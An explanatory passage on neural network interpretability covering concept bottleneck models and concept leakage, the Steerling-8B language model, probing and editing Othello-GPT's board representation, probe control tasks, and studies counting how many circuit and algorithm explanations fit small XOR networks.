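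Koh and colleagues' jointly trained model misidentified the species 19.9 per cent of the time, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network, and got 3.1 per cent of individual concepts wrong. Probes trained to read the same concepts from the ordinary network got 9.3 per cent wrong. Naming the concepts beforehand therefore made them easier to read, but made the model somewhat less accurate at identifying species. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Correcting the model's concept mistakes also improved its final answers substantially.

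### How a name fixed in training can be wrong

The bird labels contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including any whose wings were hidden or white. The labels therefore fit "belongs to a species that usually has black wings" better than "has black wings". A network could recognise a crow by its beak and then activate its "black wings" unit. Testing on held-out photographs labelled by the same vote would not reveal this, but testing on a photograph of an albino crow might.

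Koh and colleagues acknowledged that a model can score well on concepts by relying on a misleading correlation if the test cases share it. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used methods designed for already-trained networks to examine what such concepts respond to. They reported that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. So even when designers choose the names first, someone still has to examine the trained network to see whether the names fit.

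### Extra information in the exact value

A unit's name can also mislead when the unit classifies every example correctly. Suppose the "black wings" unit takes the value 0.97 for most crows and 0.88 for most blackbirds. The designers count both values as "yes", but the next layer receives the exact numbers and can learn to tell the species apart by them, even though both have black wings. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Haugeland avoided it in his formal systems by requiring every token to have a definite type and allowing no rule to depend on smaller differences.

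Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the effect with concepts that should have been useless. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to answer "is it a four?" and "is it a five?", so the right answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from its two output values whether the digit was odd or even. Since the true answers never vary, they carry no information about the digit, and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

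The values leaked information about the digit because each one depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, or between fives and other digits. Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the exact value helps to identify them. The images include no fours or fives, so a reader who relied on the labels would wrongly conclude that the model judges whether a digit is odd by checking whether it is a four or a five.

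*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept unit as leaking task information if its learned value carries more information about the final answer than the true concept label does. For the digits, the true label carries no information about the answer, so any accuracy above chance comes from leakage.

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive. The bottleneck had units for the signs of the first two numbers only. When those signs agree, they determine the answer. When they differ, the answer depends on the third number, and the first two signs can't predict it better than chance. The researchers scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. If a model uses only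 the first two signs, a "yes" and a "no" case tie when the signs differ in both, which happens for a quarter of such pairs, so the best possible AUC is 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two units also encoded the sign of the third number.

### Remedies and what they cost

In the digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept units before the network saw the final task. This order removes the training pressure to encode extra information, but the units still leaked. The researchers also tried adding an unnamed unit to hold whatever the named concepts leave out. In the three-number task, this unit did not reliably encode the missing sign, and the named units still leaked. A third remedy makes the units uncorrelated with one another, but the researchers could still predict one concept from another concept's unit. Uncorrelated quantities can still share information.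 For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

The most direct remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the three-number task, a network that received only the true 0-or-1 signs scored 0.875, so blocking the leak would lower the score from 0.999 to that level. Mahinpei and colleagues built this task to leave out a third of what the model needed, so the drop shows the effect of hard concepts when the list of concepts is incomplete and doesn't indicate the usual loss.

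The bird results give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost on real photographs. When Koh and colleagues trained the second part on the true 0-or-1 labels, so that it could not learn to exploit exact values, the species error was 24.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent when both parts were trained together. When they trained the concept units first and then let the second part learn from their exact values, the error was 24.3 per cent, so access to the exact values did not help by itself. The improvement came from letting the species penalty reshape the concept units, which can also cause them to encode other information.

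Rounding doesn't always prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about the digit images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes restricting the second part of the model too, so that it can separate two classes only by concepts that belong to one and not the other, and claims that this removes the leak.

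Leakage can be measured. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the final answer that the exact values add once the 0-or-1 values are known. Measuring leakage is necessary because a unit can predict its concept accurately and still not represent what people mean by the name, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out.

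### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to apply this method to language, a model called Steerling-8B with about eight billion parameters. The researchers have a commercial interest in the model because they work for Guide Labs, a start-up that raised $9 million according to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, and they built Clarity, a product that serves the model to users.

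Nobody could label the training text by hand, so they automated the work.

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model wrote short descriptive tags for each passage.
2. They grouped the 14 million different tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
3. A language model named each remaining cluster, and merging near-duplicates left a list of 33,732 concepts.
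4. They trained a separate network to assign these concepts to passages and ran it over the whole training text.

The names were therefore fixed before Steerling's training but assigned to clusters of tags after the clusters had formed. In a check of the names, participants saw only the words most typical of a concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of responses and an incoherent list in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. These results are good evidence that the names suit the text, but they are not evidence about the units in the network.

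The labels also apply to whole passages, usually about 150 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The penalty on the concept units is low as long as a concept's unit turns on somewhere in a passage that has the label. For most of training, nothing specified which word should turn it on.

### What the named concepts leave over

Before choosing a word, a language model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, from which its last layer calculates a score for every possible token. In Steerling, a concept module sits just before that layer and splits the hidden state into three parts:

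hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has its own direction, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. There are 33,732 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which can learn whatever the named ones don't cover. The residual is whatever both sets leave out. Because the last layer is linear, each word's score is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

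Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, but it would be exact for any set of directions, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. They acknowledge that a large residual would make the split correct but useless, so during training they randomly dropped the residual and penalised overlap between the named and unnamed concepts.

They measure success by the share of each score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed. If a word's score of 10 came from 2 points of named concepts, 7 of unnamed concepts and 1 of residual, the share would be 0.9, although only a fifth of the score came from named concepts. Training the model to follow instructions raised the share from 0.876 to 0.893, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts got worse, going from 1.546 to 2.863.

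### The cost in performance

On seven standard tests, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent, while six other open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. The Steerling paper puts the model within about 10 per cent of the others' average. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on a different set of six tests, where the strongest models in the comparison scored above 50.

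A fairer comparison, which the paper makes at smaller sizes, is between the same network with and without the concept module. The paper describes the drop in performance from adding the module as small and constant across scales, though the models with the module improved slightly faster as computing power increased. It attributes this to the smallest ones starting at a disadvantage, since the module took up 89 per cent of a model with ten million adjustable numbers but only 4 per cent of Steerling. The results are evidence against a drop that grows steeply with scale, but the small models are too unrepresentative to predict its exact size in much larger ones.

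### Can the explanations be guaranteed?

Madsen and colleagues object to interpreting a model after training on the grounds that ordinary training rewards only prediction. It does not push a network to divide its internal states into units that people would recognise, so the units that an interpretation method depends on may not exist. They add that two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so a correct explanation of one may not hold for the other. The three NETtalk networks are an example, since their hidden units did not match. Choosing the concepts before training at least gives every network the same set of names.

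Madsen and colleagues accept that methods applied after training can succeed, and argue only that nothing guarantees it. They are right, but the guarantee they offer instead is narrow. Their design ensures that each concept's contribution is part of the word's score, and that removing the contribution at the last step changes the score by a known amount. It can't ensure that the concept's name describes what the unit encodes. In their example, a "sports" unit also carries information about gender, so its name is incomplete even if they can predict its effect on the output perfectly. They also don't claim to explain the many layers that determine which concepts are active.

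Names given to concepts before training still need testing afterward, as labels chosen later do. In one test, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promotes most strongly, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

Another test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes accordingly. When the researchers added a concept's direction to the model's internal states after the main phase of training, about a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the direction was added. After they trained the model specifically to respond to such changes, its combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.020 to 1.148 out of 2. The earlier version had scored 1.156 when the concept was simply named in the prompt.

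Outside evidence is scarce. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promised that adjusting the model's concepts could replace thousands of safety training examples. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such adjustments could correct medical mistakes. Steerling recognised the danger in 47 of 132 hazardous cases written by physicians and missed it in the other 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed hazards of that type.

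| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Recognised hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 | 25 |
| Chosen at random | 26 | 29 |

Setting the selected concepts to other values did not do reliably better than random changes either. This is a poor result for repairing the model by editing its concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the names are wrong, because the researchers chose the concepts by their activations rather than their names. They also overwrote the concept values directly, whereas Madsen and colleagues add a concept's direction in earlier layers.

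A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design rules out the named concepts having no effect, since they feed directly into the scores, but they could still contribute little while the unnamed concepts mostly determine the scores.

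### Fixing the algorithm as well as the names

A concept bottleneck fixes the names of the concepts at one layer before training, and training determines the steps before and after that layer. Two other methods also fix those steps in advance.

The first is to write a program and compile it into the network's weights without any training. The staircase network is a hand-made example, if its designer starts from the rule "on if at least one switch is on, but not both" and builds one neuron for each condition. Compilers such as Tracr do this automatically for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Since the program specifies each unit's role, researchers can use a compiled network to check whether an interpretation method identifies those roles correctly. The approach works only for tasks that someone already knows how to program, and a method that succeeds on compiled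 networks may still fail on trained ones.

The second method, interchange intervention training, trains a network to match a given algorithm. For example, to make a particular neuron in a new staircase network stand for "both switches are on", the designers run the network on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). They copy that neuron's activation from the second run into the first, then let the first run finish. In the algorithm, changing "both" from no to yes turns the lamp off, so training penalises the network unless its lamp goes off. The designers repeat this with many pairs of inputs, alongside ordinary training on the task.

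This penalty specifies only what must happen when the neuron's value is copied from one run into another. The neuron could satisfy it with 0 for "both" and 1 for "not both", or with any other pair of distinguishable values. The designers have fixed the neuron's role in advance and let training determine which values encode it. They still need to test the network on pairs of inputs that were not used in training, because it may have learned to respond correctly only to the swaps it was trained on.

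## A network trained on Othello moves: a scheme chosen first and then revised

The designers of a concept bottleneck train each unit to match a named concept. Researchers can also choose the concepts first and then look for them in a network trained without those labels. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations*, using a network trained on moves from the board game Othello.

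Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs on the centre squares, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

The network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, one for each playable square. It receives the moves so far, such as C5, C4, D3 (row letter, then column number), and predicts the next one. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board, and nothing in the vocabulary shows that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Another copy,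 trained without any games that open with C5, predicted an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the time on games it could not have memorised.

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network predicted legal moves by keeping track of the board. It could instead have relied on a long list of regularities about which moves tend to follow which.

### Black, white or empty

Before examining the activations, the researchers decided to label each of the 64 squares black, white or empty. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that two conventions fix these labels. Each move token stands for a particular square, and the rules of Othello determine which board results from a series of moves. A short program can therefore label every position in every game without using the network.

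Li and colleagues then trained two kinds of probe on each layer. A *linear probe* calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A *nonlinear probe* first passes the activations through a hidden layer of its own, which lets it combine them in more complicated ways. They also trained both kinds on a copy of the network with random weights, to see how much a probe could recover from a network that had learned nothing.

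| Probe | Lowest error, random weights | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about half the time. Probes on the random network did better than that, so even random weights preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the random one. The nonlinear probe recovered the board from the trained network almost perfectly, and its poor result on random weights shows that it could not work out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

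They then tested whether the network used this information. They took a position, picked one square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on information from before the edit. If the edited board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the legal moves missing from them and the illegal moves among them.

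In 1,000 such cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are stronger evidence, because the network can't have memorised which moves follow from a position that never occurs.

### Mine or theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network using different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" (they wrote "yours") if it belonged to the opponent. They tested their probes on 1,000 games not used to train the probes.

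| Probe and labels | Highest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler, linear probe did better than the more complicated one had with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies, rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent in the last. It also reports that the linear probe works on a one-layer version of the network.

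A random network is a less useful comparison here. Nanda and colleagues' probe of one scored about 35 per cent, which is worse than always answering "empty", so something other than missing information must have held it back. Their interventions are better evidence. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer, without adjusting the activations step by step.

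| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after a nonlinear edit | Errors after adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that draw information only from every second move, and so from one player's moves. This finding did not come from the probes, and it fits labels based on whose turn it is.

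### One position under both schemes

Suppose black opens with C5, which leaves both D4 and D5 black. White replies with C4, trapping D4 between C4 and E4 and turning it white. Black then plays D3, trapping D4 between D3 and D5 and turning it black again.

| Moves so far | Player to move | D4 by colour | D4 by owner | D5 by colour | D5 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |
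| C5, C4 | Black | white | theirs | black | mine |
| C5, C4, D3 | White | black | theirs | black | theirs |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate either scheme into the other, so both describe the same three boards, but they predict different activations. A direction that represents the colour of D4 must change value after each of the last two moves, while a direction that represents its owner stays the same. For D5, the colour direction stays the same and the owner direction changes.

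The translation also explains why the first linear probe failed. For an occupied square, let owner be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", let turn be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let colour be 1 for black and −1 for white. Then:

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can only calculate a score of the form a × owner + b × turn + k, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when owner and turn are both 1 or both −1. The scores for those two cases add up to 2k, so k has to be positive. A disc is white in the other two cases, whose scores also add up to 2k, so k has to be negative. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions. The staircase lamp follows the same rule, which a network needs a hidden layer to compute.

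The nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, so it can do the multiplication itself. We would therefore expect its high accuracy if the network stores owners and turns, and the probe combines them into colours. We would also expect the linear probe's 75 per cent if half the squares are empty and the probe recognises empty squares but guesses the colour of every disc, because it would then be right on every empty square and half the discs.

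Whether a representation counts as linear thus depends on the labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine finding a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. The researchers warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since a description that seems natural to a person watching the game may not suit a network that has to predict the next move.

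### What the first scheme contributed

Li and colleagues' labels described the board correctly but did not match how the network represented it. The labels were still useful because the researchers chose them in advance and reported how badly the linear probe did. If they had searched for labels that a linear probe could read and reported only those, readers would not have known that an obvious scheme had failed.

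The researchers had assumed both that the network stored colours and that it stored them linearly, and the failure didn't show which assumption was wrong. Li and colleagues kept the labels and tried a more powerful probe, while Nanda and colleagues changed the labels and used the simple probe. Both approaches produced accurate probes and successful edits, so these results weren't enough to identify the better scheme. Nanda and colleagues' scheme is preferable because the probe does less of the computation.

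The new scheme was assigned after the fact, by researchers who already knew the earlier results on the same network. They remarked that it seems perfectly sensible in hindsight, because Othello's rules treat the two players alike. Once the scheme was fixed, however, new cases could count against it. These included held-out games and edits that remove a disc, which Li and colleagues had not tried. There are also few natural ways to relabel three kinds of square, so the accuracy of 99.6 per cent is unlikely to have come from trying many schemes until one happened to fit.

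Nanda and colleagues count black discs as "mine" after an even number of moves and white discs as "mine" after an odd number. This matches the player about to move unless someone has had to pass because they had no legal move. The network's units could therefore be following either the player or only the move count, and positions after a single pass would show which.

### Subtracting what a probe can learn by itself

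A probe is a trained network, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

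For the *control task*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. Every "dog" might be tagged as an adverb, for example. These tags are unrelated to English grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its *selectivity*.

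selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on those tags, but by 21.6 points on the random tags. It could therefore have memorised most of the real tags word by word, which makes its accuracy on them weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Limiting the nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units removes much of its ability to memorise but barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags.

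Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words might be easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

The result of a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation can't contribute to success on random labels. If activations identify each word clearly, even a simple probe can learn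 to assign it an arbitrary tag.

A control also rules out only the shortcut it is designed to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers probed states along a model's chain of reasoning. Success was more common at earlier positions, so they designed two controls. A probe could pass the first only by recognising the position, while the second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so position alone could not explain their results.

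Trying a simpler probe with different labels revealed the problem with black and white in Othello. Controls using random labels or random weights would have missed it, because they test whether a probe can do the whole task with little help from the network. The nonlinear probe relied on the network to compute who owned each disc, then did one multiplication itself to get the colour. It would pass a test for memorising and still output colours that no single direction in the network represents.

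*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. But high selectivity, like high accuracy, doesn't show that the network uses the property.

### Many local rules instead of one procedure

The labels "mine" and "theirs" describe what the network computes, but not how. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

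Later work found that much of the calculation consists of small rules about particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron, first identified by Lin and colleagues, that follows one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong. For example, if B4 already belonged to the player who moved and C4 to the opponent, the move traps nothing in that direction and C4 keeps its owner. Since the network nearly always gets the board right, its other parts must outweigh such mistakes.

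Singh and colleagues searched for these rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then tested the rules by setting neurons to zero. A move to a given square can often be legal for more than one reason, for instance because it traps discs along a diagonal or along a row. The researchers turned off the neurons whose rules matched one such pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of the matching cases and 7.9 per cent of the others. The rules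 are therefore fairly specific, but in most of the matching cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so these predictions also depend on something else.

Given these results, "the network represents the board" is a good summary of what probes can read and edit, but it doesn't mean that one part of the network stores a board and applies the rules of Othello to it. Nanda and colleagues had already found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Editing the board in those positions still changed the network's predictions, so the network seems to use the board alongside some quicker method.

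The count of 913 neurons also depends on the revised labels. Singh and colleagues' trees could test only whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, which square a player had just used, and which discs had just changed colour. Singh and colleagues had therefore fixed in advance a vocabulary that included the scheme Nanda and colleagues reached after the fact. A neuron that follows a simple rule stated in other terms, or a rule with five conditions, may count as unexplained.

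### Changing the unit again

A linear probe learns a separate direction for each of three states (empty, mine or theirs) on each of 64 squares, 192 directions in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one list of numbers for each square and one for each state, along with a rule for combining them. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Two dimensions were enough for the lists for the three states, one mainly separating empty squares from occupied ones and the other separating "mine" from "theirs".

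This is closer to an interpretation scheme than 192 separate labels are, because the same "mine" applies to every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg could also calculate the original linear directions from their probe's parameters. When they edited the board with each probe in 1,000 held-out cases, both left almost no errors, so the interventions give no reason to prefer either description. The argument for the new one is that it is shorter and explains a pattern among the directions that the linear probe doesn't.

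The edits also make it unclear which layers belong to the unit. One layer is enough for a probe to read the board, but Nanda and colleagues had to edit several to change the network's predictions reliably. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes this to the way transformers work, with several layers possibly building and using the same representation.

### When the board is not the whole state

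Evidence that networks represent the board internally now extends beyond Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching their features to the board without supervision. But the label "board" also implies that the order of earlier moves shouldn't matter when two games reach the same board with the same player to move.

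Not every Othello network meets this condition. Li and colleagues also trained a version on a dataset of about 140,000 championship games. Their nonlinear probe read the board from this network's internal states with 9.4 per cent error at best, compared with 25.4 per cent for a network with random weights. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Vafa and colleagues later found that an Othello network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games did treat the same board as the same state.

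A probe can recover much of the board from a network whose predictions also depend on how the game reached that board. Held-out championship games may not reveal this dependence, because they tend to follow the same familiar openings. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on games with different rules, so the same series of moves can lead to different boards. A label that depends only on the moves then applies to different cases than one that depends on the board.

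## A small network for which every explanation was listed

The Othello researchers tried two sets of labels for the board, and both led to accurate probes and successful edits. Nobody knows how many other descriptions would also have worked, because a network of that size has too many to test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to check nearly all the candidate explanations, and counted those that met the field's standards. They wanted to know whether those standards provide *identifiability*, meaning that exactly one explanation meets them.

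### Copying a state from one run into another

The strictest standard in the study is causal alignment, which researchers test with *interchange interventions*, copying internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another. Interchange intervention training uses these copies to shape a network, but they can also test one that is already trained.

1. Run the network on one input, called the base, and on another, called the source.
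2. Copy the activation of one unit from the source run into the base run, let the base run finish, and note the output.
3. Do the same in the proposed algorithm, copying the quantity that the unit is supposed to stand for.
4. Repeat this for every pair of inputs and count how often the two outputs agree.

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which network and algorithm agree ÷ all pairs

Alignment is perfect when accuracy is 1 for every quantity in the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out the general theory behind such tests, causal abstraction, which describes when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a more detailed system.

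The hand-built staircase network has two switches, so there are four possible inputs and 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Neuron h1 is on when at least one switch is on, and h2 is on when both are. The lamp is on when h1 is on and h2 is off. Three algorithms that compute XOR score as follows.

| Proposed algorithm | Quantity matched to h1 | Quantity matched to h2 | Agreement for h1 | Agreement for h2 |
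|---|---|---|---|---|
| On if "at least one" is true and "both" is false | at least one | both | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| On if "at least one" and "both" have different answers | at least one | both | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| On if "only the first" or "only the second" is true | only the first | only the second | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

The algorithm in the middle row matches the network at every step on all four ordinary inputs. It fails when the base is (0, 0), the source is (1, 1) and the copied neuron is h2. The network then has h1 off and h2 on, so its lamp stays off, but the algorithm gets two different answers and turns the lamp on. No ordinary input produces this combination, so watching the network run on ordinary inputs could not have distinguished the two algorithms.

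The bottom row describes the other staircase network from the start, which has a neuron for each switch on its own. It is the wrong account of this network but still agrees on 10 of the 16 pairs, so a middling score is weak evidence that an account is right.

Even in this network, more than one algorithm passes. A second algorithm counts the switches that are on and lights the lamp when the count is 1. It also scores 16 out of 16 if the count is matched to h1 and h2 together. But it is a coarser description of the same steps, so nobody has to choose between the two.

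### Finding the circuit first, or the algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues sorted the field's methods into two strategies. Researchers using the *circuit-first* strategy look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that leads from input to output. They delete everything else and run the circuit alone. If it still gives every right answer, it is a perfect circuit. The researchers then work out what its neurons mean, so they assign the meanings after examining the activations.

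In the *algorithm-first* strategy, researchers write down an algorithm and then search the network for units that match its steps. They fix the meanings before examining the activations and use the search only to decide which units to assign them to.

The main example was a network trained on XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. For the circuit-first strategy, the computer listed every circuit and kept the perfect ones. It then searched each circuit layer by layer for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted each neuron. A gate fitted if some threshold on the neuron's activation separated the cases where the gate outputs true from those where it outputs false. For the algorithm-first strategy, the computer tried assigning the steps of each algorithm to every group of neurons and kept the assignments that had perfect interchange accuracy.

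In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues report results for another XOR network of the same size, on which they tested every suitable formula instead of just two.

| | Main example | Network in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms perfectly aligned | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to place them in the network | 159 | 12 |

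In the main example, each perfect circuit had 535.8 readings on average. The 159 placements seem unusually many, since networks in a later comparison had about ten on average.

Proposing the algorithm first left far fewer explanations, but still more than one, since both algorithms tested on the main example passed. A researcher who had proposed only one of them would have fixed the meanings in advance and reported perfect alignment, with no sign that the other would have done just as well.

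### What the alternatives disagree about

The disagreement is smaller than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the appendix network, and the list shows where some of the variety comes from.

One neuron in that circuit is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. It means "not both" if the line between high and low activity is drawn at −0.003, and "neither" if the line is drawn at 0.321. The obvious reading is that the neuron counts the inputs that are off, but the search allowed only yes-or-no meanings, so it had to group three levels into two and found two ways to do it. Haugeland's interpreter did not have to choose where to divide the printed marks, because they were distinct before anyone gave them meanings.

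Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. In one, the output neuron is on whenever a certain neuron in the previous layer is off. In another, the output neuron is on only when that neuron is off and the other neuron in its layer is on. These gates disagree only when both neurons in the previous layer are off, and no input turns both off under the meanings assigned to those neurons. The top two rows of the staircase table differ in the same way. An interchange intervention can expose this kind of difference, which helps explain why so few algorithms survived the algorithm-first search.

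The four surviving formulas also overlap. One turns the output on if "at least one" and "not both" are true, and another turns it on unless "both" or "neither" is true. The published placements put these quantities at the same neurons, so the two formulas make the same distinctions with true and false swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way. The four formulas therefore reduce to two algorithms. One computes XOR directly, and the other computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is on. Some readers would count these as one algorithm, because the second only adds a superfluous step.

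Merging the duplicates still doesn't produce a unique answer. Under either algorithm, "at least one" can be mapped to either of two neurons, so a researcher who wanted to know which neuron to change would get two answers, both with perfect scores.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, trained on several logic gates. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. The circuit-first totals are underestimates because the search left out the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of one algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit.

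Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits the idea that a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons to support alternative explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from about 107,000 to 285,000.

No one can list every circuit in a large network, but researchers can look for counterexamples. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, which had ten neurons in all, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

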